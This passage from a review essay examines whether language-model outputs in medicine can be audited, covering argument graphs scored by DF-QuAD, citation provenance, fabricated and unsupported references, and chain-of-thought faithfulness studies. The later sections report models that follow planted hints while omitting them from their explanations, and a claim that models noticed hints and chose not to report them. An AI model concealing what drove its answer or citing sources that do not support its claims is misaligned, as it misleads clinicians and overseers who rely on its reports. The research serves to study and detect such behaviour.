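Other researchers have tried to detect the overlap automatically. In *Gradual Semantics Accounting for Similarity between Arguments*, Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues designed rules for arguments that are not fully independent. *A Context-Sensitive Multi-Level Similarity Framework for First-Order Logic Arguments* (2026) proposes ways to measure how much arguments overlap so that a program can reduce their joint effect. *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) collects arguments from several language models and can merge those with similar meanings.

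Similarity of meaning, however, is a poor guide to whether two papers report on the same patients. Two independent trials of drug D could produce almost identical sentences, and merging them would lose evidence. Two papers on one trial might stress different results and look unrelated. The trial's registration number would be a safer basis for merging.

### When a language model writes the arguments

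In argumentative language models, or ArgLLMs, a language model writes the arguments and chooses their scores, and DF-QuAD calculates the verdict. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) tested the method on true-or-false claims in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*. The model writes one argument for the claim and one against it, and in a deeper version it also writes one for and one against each of those. In response to a separate prompt, it rates its confidence in each argument from 0% to 100%. The claim starts either at 0.5 or at a score from the model, and the program judges it true if its final strength is above 0.5.

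A user can contest the verdict by changing a score or adding an argument. In one example, the program wrongly rejected a claim because of a fallacious argument with a score of 0.9. Lowering that score to 0.5 reversed the verdict. Freedman and colleagues prove that raising the score of an argument on the claim's side never weakens the claim, a guarantee that users don't have when they try to correct a chatbot by arguing with it.

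On 500 medical claims, half of them true, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time when the researchers asked it directly. The ArgLLM version was right 83% of the time when the model also gave the claim a starting score, but only 74% when the claim started at 0.5 and the verdict depended entirely on the two arguments. The drop suggests that much of the method's accuracy came from the model's starting score, for which the graph contains no reason.

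One of the paper's examples, the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works, shows how this happens. The supporting argument, that the works were controversial, scores 0.85, and the opposing argument, that precise historical records are unavailable, scores 0.70. The claim's final score is 0.75. DF-QuAD would give only 0.575 from a neutral starting score, so the model must have scored the claim at about 0.71 before weighing either argument.

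Han and colleagues repeated the comparison with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 2,186 questions about the outcomes of debates, court cases and online discussions. ArgLLM, with a starting score of 0.5, was right about 65% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the model when asked directly. Their own method generates arguments from each speaker's point of view and takes the starting score from a second model. It reached 78.4%, but the second model alone reached 77.0%. When the second model's confidence was at least 80%, adding the arguments corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

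The fixed rule, DF-QuAD, did well in this test. When Han and colleagues gave a language model the same graph and scores and asked it to judge, it was right 75.1% of the time, about three points below DF-QuAD. ArgLLM's weaker results therefore seem to come more from its starting arguments and scores than from how it combines them.

### ArgEval: guidelines as reusable graphs

An ArgLLM builds a new graph for every question, so correcting one graph does not help with the next. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) addresses this with ArgEval and tests it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

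A language model first reads four clinical guidelines and lists the treatments they mention, of which the researchers kept nine. For each treatment, the model writes a general graph of arguments for and against it, gives each argument a base score, and states when that argument applies. For example, one argument against surgery applies if the tumour involves a part of the brain that controls an essential function, or if the patient scores below 50 on a standard 100-point scale of daily functioning. The model turns these conditions into a form that a program can check.

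When a patient arrives, the model only extracts facts such as age and tumour location from the case description. Ordinary software then removes the arguments whose conditions the patient does not meet, and DF-QuAD scores each treatment. The base scores are the same for every patient, so doctors could review them before anyone uses the system.

The researchers generated 360 short patient descriptions by combining four clinical factors with the patient's sex, which should make no difference. An algorithm based on an oncologist's rules labelled each treatment as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended. The accuracy measure was lenient because the labels' score ranges overlapped. For instance, a score of 0.4 counted as correct for both "maybe" and "not recommended".

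| Method | Scores matching the label, gpt-oss-20b | Scores matching the label, Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly, with the guidelines | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| ArgLLMs, adapted to treatments (four versions) | 84.3% to 86.8% | 82.2% to 86.2% |
| ArgEval (eight versions) | 44.3% to 84.9% | 62.8% to 88.2% |

The best version of ArgEval had the highest score in the table, but the spread of scores across versions matters more. This is because nobody knew before the test which version would do best, and a fault in a general graph affects every patient the graph applies to. Every version of ArgEval also took much less computation than direct questioning, with the model generating less than half as much text.

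To test contestability, Dejl and colleagues took a middling version of the system, which matched 80.1% of the labels, and corrected its recommendations for one patient. It had rightly recommended a short course of radiotherapy, but it ranked two unsuitable treatments, a full course of radiotherapy and surgery, above the drug temozolomide. In the graph for the full course, arguments in its favour outweighed arguments that a shorter course usually suits elderly patients better, so the researchers lowered the scores of the arguments for the full course and raised those of the arguments for a shorter one. The system had also failed to recognise that a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, made surgery unsuitable, so they clarified the descriptions of two facts the model had to extract. These changes raised the match rate across all 360 patients to 87.8%, level with asking the model directly.

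The gain is encouraging, but the patients were combinations of the same few factors, and a third of them had tumours in the thalamus. Real patients vary more, so one correction might help fewer of them. A mistaken correction would also affect every patient it applied to. The clarified descriptions are the better of the two repairs because they record a medical fact that someone can check. For the other repair, the researchers adjusted the argument scores for the full course of radiotherapy until that treatment fell just below 0.5.

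*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that automates this kind of adjustment. It starts from the strength a user wants a claim to have and searches for changes to the link weights that would produce it. This could help a user find a faulty link, but it could equally help someone justify a conclusion they had already chosen. An auditable system should therefore record every change and the reason for it.

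### One body of evidence, three patients

Marcos, Tzavellos and Nanda (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Clinical Reasoning*, propose a way to weigh evidence without numerical scores. They start from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, which separates a claim from its data, the warrant that connects the two, the qualifiers that limit the claim and the rebuttals that might defeat it. A language model would extract these parts from research abstracts, and ordinary code would then weigh the resulting reasons.

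The example is semaglutide, a drug that reduced body weight by 14.9% on average in a trial of adults with obesity. The framework ranks a trial's main result above the side effects recorded in the same trial, and ranks both above safety reports collected after a drug goes on sale. A side effect counts as a reason against prescribing only if the patient is especially vulnerable to it.

| Patient | Reasons for and against | Does the ranking settle it? | Does caution settle it? | Result |
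|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity only | Weight loss; nothing against | Not needed | Not needed | Prescribe |
| Obesity and a digestive condition | Weight loss; digestive side effects | No, because the patient's condition offsets it | No, because the harm is manageable | Undecided |
| Obesity and a history of depression | Weight loss; disputed reports of psychiatric harm | No, because the patient's history offsets it | Yes, because the possible harm is grave | Withhold |

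A doctor who disagrees with the third result can find the step to dispute. The evidence of psychiatric harm is the weakest of the three kinds, and it prevails only because the last rule gives priority to very severe harms. A doctor could also challenge the first result, because the framework gives digestive side effects no weight for patients who had no previous condition, even though these effects can trouble them too.

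"Undecided" is a useful answer, because DF-QuAD would have turned the same conflict into a number. But Marcos and colleagues present the three patients as illustrations, not clinical advice. They are still building and validating the system, so there is no evidence yet that a language model can extract the reasons reliably or that the rules' conclusions would match those of good doctors.

### Faithful by construction?

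Freedman et al. and Dejl et al. both describe their graphs as faithful explanations. They are right about the last stage of the process, because DF-QuAD calculates the verdict from the graph alone. Anyone with the graph can repeat the calculation and see how a different score would change the result.

However, Barez and colleagues' standard requires a faithful explanation to identify all the causally important factors. The base scores are among the most important, and the graph does not explain them. An auditor can see that an argument scored 0.85 but not why it didn't score 0.6, a difference that could be enough to reverse the verdict. The model may also have been biased towards one answer from the start and generated arguments and scores to fit it. An auditor could ask the model to explain a score, but a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its output.

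The ArgLLM prompt asks for a single score that covers both whether an argument is true and how well it supports the claim. This makes the scores harder to interpret, because a true but irrelevant argument could get the same score as a relevant but doubtful one. MYCIN's certainty factors similarly mixed likelihood and danger. When Han and colleagues scored truth and relevance separately, accuracy rose slightly, from 76.7% to 78.4%.

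Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, compared asking a model directly for a score with three methods that generate several answers and measure how much they agree. Asking directly was the best method, or not significantly worse than the best, in all 36 set-ups. The models were small and the researchers ran each set-up once. The result supports asking directly as a practical choice, but the study tested only whether the scores lead to correct verdicts, so it doesn't show whether anyone can justify the scores.

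MArgE has a separate model judge each argument's relevance, factual accuracy and ambiguity, then choose one of seven labels, which the program converts into a numerical score. These criteria give the auditor some idea of what the score should reflect. But because the record contains only one label for each argument, the auditor cannot tell whether an argument scored low for being false or for being vague.

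### How medicine grades evidence

Many medical guideline panels already give reasons for their judgements of how strong the evidence is. They use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. A panel rates all the evidence on one outcome together, such as every trial that measured whether a drug prevents strokes.

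Evidence from randomised trials normally starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies with a low one. The panel can lower the rating for five reasons: flaws in how researchers ran the studies, inconsistent results, evidence that only indirectly addresses the question, imprecise estimates, and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. It can raise the rating of observational evidence, for instance when the effect is very large. The panel records the reason for each change, then decides separately how strongly to recommend the treatment, taking into account harms, costs and what patients value.

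In the running case, reviewers should group the two papers as reports of one trial before rating the evidence. They might then lower the rating from high to moderate because a single trial gives an imprecise estimate. After the retraction, they would exclude the trial, leaving no evidence to rate.

GRADE also relies on judgement, and two panels can disagree about whether an estimate is too imprecise. But they can check their judgements against the number of patients and the range of plausible effects, whereas a base score of 0.6 on its own gives them nothing to check. A language model could make the same five judgements about each body of evidence before a program built the graph. To use the ratings in DF-QuAD, someone would still have to assign a number to "moderate", and that choice could change the verdict.

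## Does the cited evidence support the claim?

GRADE panels read the trials they rate, but a program that weighs evidence often starts from someone else's statement that a paper reports a benefit. If the paper reports something different, the program can calculate correctly and still produce a misleading result. An auditor therefore needs a record that links each claim to the passage it is based on.

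### Tying a claim to its source

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a general vocabulary for such records. Its *PROV-DM* (2013) describes the history of anything in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a dataset or a paper. An activity, such as an analysis, happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears responsibility and can be a person, an organisation or a program. Links record, for example, that an analysis used a dataset or that a paper derives from a trial.

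PROV leaves open when one thing counts as derived from another. In W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting is not derived from that paint even though the painter used it. A research agent may likewise open ten papers and take its conclusion from one. Its log shows ten uses, but someone still has to record which paper the conclusion came from. Even then, the paper may not support the conclusion, because a careless summary is still derived from the paper it misreports.

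A nanopublication applies the same idea to a single claim. The metadata organisation Dublin Core describes its three parts: the assertion, how the assertion came about, and who published it and when. Authors can withdraw only their own nanopublications, according to Knowledge Pixels' *If I find an error in a nanopublication*, so one that rests on a retracted trial may stay listed until its author withdraws it. The format was also designed for claims from a single source. Giachelle, Marchesin and colleagues, in *Extending Nanopublications with Knowledge Provenance for Multi-Source Scientific Assertions*, propose a fourth part for claims that draw on several sources.

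An evidence graph stores many claims as links between things, such as a drug and a disease, and can keep the source passage with each link. A record for the invented drug trial might look like this, if the trial had enrolled only adults in the early stages of disease X:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Drug D slows disease X |
| Conditions | Adults with early disease, treated for 12 months |
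| Passage | "Over 12 months, early-stage patients declined more slowly on drug D than on placebo." |
| Source | First paper, results section |
| Source derives from | Trial T, identified by its registration number |
| Who extracted the claim | A named language model, on behalf of a named researcher |
| Does the passage support the claim? | Yes, under the stated conditions; the researcher checked |

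The second paper would have its own passage but the same trial number. When the journal retracts the trial, a program can search for everything that derives from T and find both papers and any claims taken from them. PROV has links for the source, the trial and the extraction, but none that means "supports", so the designer has to add the last row.

### Four ways a citation can fail

| Failure | Example from the drug case | What software can do |
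|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | The reference names a paper that nobody wrote | Look up the identifier or web address |
| The source does not say this | The paper is about another drug | Compare the claim with the passage, with a fair number of mistakes |
| The source says this under narrower conditions | The claim covers all patients, but the trial covered only early disease | Make the same comparison, if the claim and passage both state their conditions |
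| The source says this and is wrong | The trial's data are unsound | Look up known retractions, but not errors that nobody has found |

Invented sources are the easiest to catch. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses cited by ten older models and agents. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the addresses neither opened nor appeared in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages. These had probably never existed, although the archive is incomplete and a few may once have been real. The researchers then gave three models a tool for testing addresses and let them correct their answers, and the share of confirmed dead addresses fell below 1% for all three. In a preliminary trial, a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that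 it had already flagged.

### Citing from memory

An address or identifier can be real and still lead to the wrong paper. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on 36 written scenarios about three pairs of nerve and muscle diseases that doctors easily confuse. The researchers describe the scenarios as clinician-validated, although the specialist who reviewed them refined only 22. The models could not search, so they answered from memory. The PubMed database gives each medical paper an identifying number, and the researchers looked up every such number in the answers.

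| System | Told to cite? | Different identifiers | Relevant | Real paper, wrong field | No such paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 0 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-v3 | No | 0 | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 0 | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 577 | 88 (15.3%) | 455 (78.9%) | 34 (5.9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 415 | 49 (11.8%) | 331 (79.8%) | 35 (8.4%) |
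| DeepSeek-v3 | Yes | 163 | 17 (10.4%) | 135 (82.8%) | 11 (6.7%) |
| The researchers' evidence graph | Supplied with identifiers | 203 | 203 (100%) | 0 | 0 |

When told to cite, the models mostly gave identification numbers that belonged to real papers on unrelated subjects. A program that checked only whether each paper existed would have passed more than 90% of them. Papers counted as "relevant" if their titles contained one of 30 terms for these diseases, which is a weak test. The results are weak evidence about models that can search. Doctors accepted about 95% of the references given by DeepRare, a diagnostic system that looks up literature as it works.

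The researchers' own system, HEG-TKG, is a temporal knowledge graph, in which many links record when in the course of a disease something happens. For example, boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy lose the ability to walk at about age 9 to 13. Language models extracted most of the links from PubMed abstracts, each with an identifier and a quotation. For each scenario, software retrieves the relevant links and GPT-4.1 writes an answer from them. All 203 identifiers were relevant, as expected, because the software supplied them from a collection gathered for these six diseases.

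Ahmed and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare 200 claims with the abstracts cited for them. It classified 53% of the claims as following from the abstract, 1% as contradicting it, and 46% as on topic but not stated in it. Ahmed and colleagues report 99% agreement, which counts every claim that the abstract did not contradict. Some of the 46% may have support in the full papers, which GPT-4.1 did not read. But GPT-4.1 had also written the answers, so its ratings may be too favorable.

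Only 37% of the claims in HEG-TKG's answers had an identifier. Ahmed and colleagues argue that a doctor can trace the rest too, because the system saves all the links it gave the model, an average of 181 per scenario. One of their own experiments counts against this. When they planted 15 false statements in the evidence, the model still gave the correct answer in 12 cases, presumably from its training. Since the model can answer without relying on the evidence supplied, an uncited claim may not be based on the saved links. In two cases the model repeated the false statement, once saying that steroids, the standard treatment for Duchenne, make the disease worse.

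The study also gave GPT-4.1 ordinary text passages from overlapping sources, and its answers contained no verifiable citations. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that traceability requires a graph. But they supplied the passages without identifiers, so the model had none to copy. A fairer test would have attached an identifier to each passage.

Three neurologists, who did not know which system had written each answer, rated HEG-TKG's answers 0.67 to 1.65 points higher for verifiability, on a five-point scale, than those GPT-4.1 wrote from memory. Three language models acting as judges at first rated how well referenced the text looked, and gave similar average scores of 4.59 for HEG-TKG and 4.34 for GPT-4.1. After the researchers showed them the results of the PubMed lookups, the scores were 4.65 and 1.38.

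HEG-TKG could also repeat the double count from the drug trial. It grades a claim "bronze" if one model extracted it from one paper, and "silver" if two models agree or two papers support it. The second paper on drug D would have its own PubMed identifier, so the claim could rise from bronze to silver without data from any new patients.

### Citing after a search

Models that search the web cite real and relevant pages far more often than models that don't, but those pages often don't support the claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, none of which is now the strongest. For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. A language model judged that the cited pages supported between 39% (GPT-5 Mini) and 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of claims. The gap is clearest for GPT-5.4. All its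 links worked and 94% were on topic, but only 48% of its claims were judged to have support.

Citations supported fewer claims when the models searched more. When the researchers limited the models to two tool calls, the cited sources supported about 80% of claims. With a limit of 150, they supported 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 17% for GPT-5.4. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. The scoring may explain part of the drop, because it applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. A model's own summary sentence could therefore count as a failed citation.

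Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, investigated where such errors arise. In many research systems, several agents pass notes to each other before an orchestrator assembles the report. They compared what each agent wrote with what it had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. About 31% of those were statements that its material did not support, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source or using a note that had none. Many claims that fail a citation check may therefore have support in the system's notes, where the reader cannot find it.

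Agents that summarised one document at a time made few mistakes. The MS-Agent system had an error rate of 0.9% for such summaries, whereas AI-Q's summaries of all the results of a search had errors in 62% of sentences. Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it the original passages instead of another agent's notes. These changes raised the share of claims with adequate citations by about five percentage points.

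All these figures depend on software judges. People agreed with Hirsch and colleagues' judge on 76% of 50 sentences. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) reports 88% agreement between GPT-4 and doctors on whether medical sources supported statements. Judges of this quality can show that one system cites much better than another, but an auditor checking a particular claim should still read the cited passage.

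Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) later published that work as SourceCheckup in *Nature Communications*. Ahmed and colleagues cite its finding that sources failed to support 50% to 90% of responses from earlier models. That range is for whole responses, so it is not comparable with Onweller and colleagues' rates for single claims.

### Scoring a whole report

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose that developers score research agents on how easily someone can audit each claim. Their standard has four measures:

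| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to sources ÷ all claims |
| Provenance soundness | Citations whose source supports the claim strongly enough ÷ all citations |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the report discloses ÷ all conflicts between its sources |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim |

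Soundness is the measure that would detect when a source's findings apply under narrower conditions than the claim. Rasheed and colleagues describe how ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, planned correct syntheses but credited the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials. They attribute this to search software that ranks papers by similarity of meaning. A paper showing that a treatment works and one showing that it fails mention the same things, so both rank highly.

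People won't check a record if checking it takes too long. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that verifying the 28 or so claims in a typical uncited answer by hand would take about 70 minutes, far longer than a consultation. Rasheed and colleagues call an agent auditable only if checking its claims takes much less effort than producing them. Rasheed's team illustrates their measures with an invented report and has not yet scored any real agents.

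The proposed measures test whether a report matches its sources, not whether those sources are independent or sound. In the drug trial case, a report that says drug D slowed disease X in early-stage patients, and cites both papers, would get full marks for coverage and soundness. It would keep them after the retraction, because the text of both papers is unchanged. The contradiction measure also counts only conflicts among the papers the agent retrieved, so an agent could score well by never finding the papers that disagree.

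### Evidence that fits the question

Bowers and Ludäscher argue in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures* that the right form of evidence depends on the field and on who is asking. Their proposal, TAIR (Trustworthy AI Results), requires evidence for each answer that someone can check without trusting the model. In one example, Claude had to show that N = 474,397,531 is prime. It gave the factorization N − 1 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³ and a number *a*, called a witness. N is prime if *a*^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N, and *a*^((N−1)/p) does not for every prime factor p of N − 1. A short program can confirm this, and Claude then produced a proof that Lean could check.

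Their other example is a US Supreme Court case about whether a woman could sue a hotel over its website. Claude turned the written briefs into a graph of 40 arguments, with 52 attacks and 40 supports, and wrote a program to check it. The program reported that the arguments respected the order in which the parties had filed their briefs, without comparing any dates. Bowers and Ludäscher invite readers to inspect the code and decide whether to trust it, which is good advice for any check that a model writes for its own work.

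Neither example is medical, and no short calculation can settle whether a drug works. The closest equivalent for a drug claim might be the source passage, the trial's registration and conditions, and a GRADE rating with the reasons for it.

### When the literature is wrong

A claim that accurately reports its source can still be wrong if the source is wrong. Retractions are the easiest warning of this to look up, yet many tools miss them. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free AI tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted papers, asking five questions about each. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for eight papers. Three tools marketed for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not answer all five correctly for any paper. When asked for an overview of a topic, SciSpace included the retracted paper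 without a warning in eight of the 15 cases.

Being better at finding sources can lead a model to rely more on retracted work. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three models on 93 questions drawn from retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o was the best at identifying the paper behind a question, and it based 74 of its answers on retracted work, compared with 53 for Grok 3 and one for DeepSeek.

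Checking every reference against a list of retractions would prevent many of these errors, but not all of them. *Predicting retracted research* notes that the Retraction Watch database is incomplete and that journals sometimes remove papers without notice. The second paper on drug D has no notice, so it would also pass the check.

Checking published papers misses results that were never published. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the journal articles about them. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in articles that made the result look positive, and only three were published in line with the FDA's judgement. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared to be positive, while the FDA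 had judged only 51% of all 74 trials positive.

An agent that read all those articles and cited each one accurately would have reached the same mistaken view. Software can search trial registries for completed studies with no published results and add an entry for each one to an evidence graph. The entry would not include the trial's findings, but an auditor could see from it that the published papers may not be all the evidence.

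## Is a language model's written reasoning a record of how it reached its answer?

A cited passage can support a claim without having influenced the model that made it. When Ahmed and colleagues planted false statements in GPT-4.1's evidence, it usually still answered correctly. A model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, may likewise have had no influence on its answer. Researchers test this by changing something and checking whether the answer changes. Close reading isn't enough, because an invented explanation can be medically sound.

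### How to test an explanation

Suppose a model has read both papers on drug D and gives a probability of 0.5 that the drug works, explaining that the papers share a registration number and so report one trial. A researcher could delete the number from both papers. If the model had relied on it, the probability should rise towards 0.8, the figure for two separate trials. The researcher could also edit the model's reasoning to say that the numbers differ, let the model continue, and see whether it answers 0.8. Or the researcher could add a hint, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is 0.9". If the model switches to 0.9 but its explanation still mentions only the papers, the explanation has left out the hint that changed the answer.

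In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues biased older models by putting the right answer to every example question in the same position. This cut accuracy by up to 36%, and none of the models' explanations mentioned the pattern. The same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut short or corrupted Claude models' reasoning and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. In 2025, Anthropic planted hints for two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

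### Removing the evidence a model cites

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions, which are in the style of US medical licensing exams. Each model gave its answer with up to five reasoning steps, and each step had to quote the words in the question that it relied on. The researchers then redacted one quotation at a time from the question and asked it again. Only 10% to 12% of the redactions changed the answer. The researchers interpret this as a sign that many of the stated reasons had not driven the answer.

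But the researchers removed words from the question, not from the model's reasoning, and the question often repeated the same information elsewhere. In one item, a baby with light skin and silver hair has had repeated infections. The model quotes "recurrent bacterial infections", so the researchers redact that phrase. The next sentence still includes the baby's several hospital stays for bacterial infections, and the remaining clues point to the same rare disease.

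Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) object in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that removing one reasoning step at a time cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats information in the remaining steps. A doctor with three good reasons for a diagnosis, for example, would keep it after losing one. Removing several reasons together would be a better test, and Afolabi and colleagues suggest it for future work.

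They also argue that removals helped more often than they hurt, but average accuracy fell for all three models. For ChatGPT, 31% of removals corrected the answer on the 8 questions it had got wrong, and 5% spoiled the answer on the 92 it had got right. Because the second group was so much larger, the removals did more harm than good overall.

### Are accurate or consistent models more faithful?

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) examined whether faithfulness could be inferred from something easier to measure, using six models, mostly open ones, and 150 MedQA questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed these concepts from the question one at a time. About 23% of removals changed the answer. The share was 21% when the model's original answer was right and 40% when it was wrong. The share was also lower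 for models and questions where repeated attempts gave the same answer.

Models often gave the same answer for different stated reasons. Pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time, but on average only 9% of the concepts they cited overlapped. MiniMax-M2.5 and MedGemma agreed on 94% of answers, yet also shared only 9% of their cited concepts.

These results are a good reason not to treat accuracy or agreement as evidence of faithfulness. They do not show that right answers come with less faithful explanations, because the measure favours unstable models. A model that is guessing may change its answer after any edit, and the test then counts the removed concept as a real cause. Bolla and colleagues also reworded each question without changing its medical content, which gives a rough idea of how often this happens:

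| Model | Answer changed after losing a cited concept | Answer changed after a rewording |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 14% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 16% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 10% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 28% | 30% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% |

For the last three models, rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as removing a supposed reason for it. The overlap figure has a similar weakness. When the researchers asked a model the same question ten times, its lists of concepts overlapped by only 3% to 13%, depending on the model. Much of the disagreement between models may therefore come from which concepts they happened to list or how they worded them.

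### Changing a fact in the reasoning

A more direct test is to edit the reasoning itself. Bhowal, Gir Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, two medical models that answer questions about scans. A separate language model changed one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as which side of the body a mass was on, and stated what answer the edited version implied. An edit counted as a success if the medical model switched to that answer. The main results come mostly from yes-or-no questions, where any change of answer counts as a success, so the researchers also checked how often rewording alone changed the answer.

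When the researchers presented the edited text as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med followed it in 33% of cases and MedGemma in 56%. When they inserted it as if the model had just written it and let the model continue from there, the rates rose to 74% and 62%. Rewording the evidence without changing any clinical facts altered fewer than 3% of answers, so sensitivity to wording cannot explain these results.

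Both models therefore used their written reasoning most of the time. They responded least to changes between left and right, which matter a great deal in surgery. When the researchers replaced the scan with a plain grey image, both models relied more on the text. The test shows that the written reasoning can determine the answer, but the reasoning may still leave out other factors that affected it.

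### Planting a hint

Hints test for such omissions. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each MedQA question saying that a particular option was correct, and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning with the answer. When the hint was wrong, the models usually followed it:

| Model | Right answers without a hint, out of 100 | Wrong hints followed | Explanations that cited the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
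| ChatGPT-5 | 91 | 74 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 85 | 0 |

Claude followed wrong hints about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned them. None of the models cited the hint when it was correct. The software detected acknowledgements by looking for set phrases, so it may have missed subtle acknowledgements.

The model's failure to mention the hint is more serious than its decision to follow it. The user had said outright which answer was correct, so following the hint is not very surprising. But if a referral letter named the wrong disease and the model repeated it without mentioning the letter, a doctor who saw only the model's explanation might take it for an independent second opinion.

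Two studies cover more recent models, though not the strongest of late 2026. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 models in December 2025 with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Under ordinary instructions, the models' explanations mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. The rate was 2% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Mehta asked the models afterward whether they had noticed a hint, 99.4% of the answers were yes.

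Mehta concludes that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them. The follow-up answers are limited evidence for this, because the hint was still in the conversation and the model could have first noticed it then. The 20.7% figure also includes trials in which the hint made no difference to the answer, and an explanation can reasonably leave out such a hint.

Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning had no significant effect on how often they reported hints. Telling them to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100%, but accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points. In a control test with no hints, 68.2% of responses still counted as reporting one. The detector may have misclassified some of these, because it searched for words such as "hint" and "notice" and could have counted a response that said there were no hints.

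*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with publicly downloadable weights and counted only the 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. According to a language model used as a judge, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often. Models acknowledged the hint most often when it was presented as coming from a stolen answer key (79.4%) and least often when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer (35.5%).

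Young also searched for hint-related words in the models' thinking (the long working-out before the reply) and, separately, in their replies. They appeared in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. A harness that saves only the reply would therefore lose most of the evidence that a hint had influenced the answer.

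The rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 32% of the time in Mehta's study, 39% in Anthropic's, 59% in one by James Chua and Owain Evans, and 75% in Young's. Young also judged the same explanations in two ways for hints that cited a professor. The stricter method, which checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint, gave 54%, while the other accepted any matching phrase as an acknowledgement and gave 97%. A developer who reports a single faithfulness score should therefore also say how the hints were worded and what counted as acknowledging one.

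### Incomplete or misleading?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) wrote *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* partly as a reply to Barez and colleagues. They argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model carries out many computations at once, and any readable account has to leave most of them out, so an explanation that omits a hint may still describe reasoning that helped produce the answer.

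Researchers repeated the usual hint test on three small models, and it marked at least 80% of explanations as unfaithful. They then replaced each of those explanations with three dots. In many settings more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did, so the written reasoning had mattered in those cases. In tests of two larger models, the share of answers that changed reached 72% for one type of hint.

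Another of their experiments separates two routes by which a hint can act. Let *x* be the question, *x*ₕ the question with a hint, *c* the reasoning the model writes without the hint and *c*ₕ the reasoning it writes with it. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer, then on average over the questions

direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

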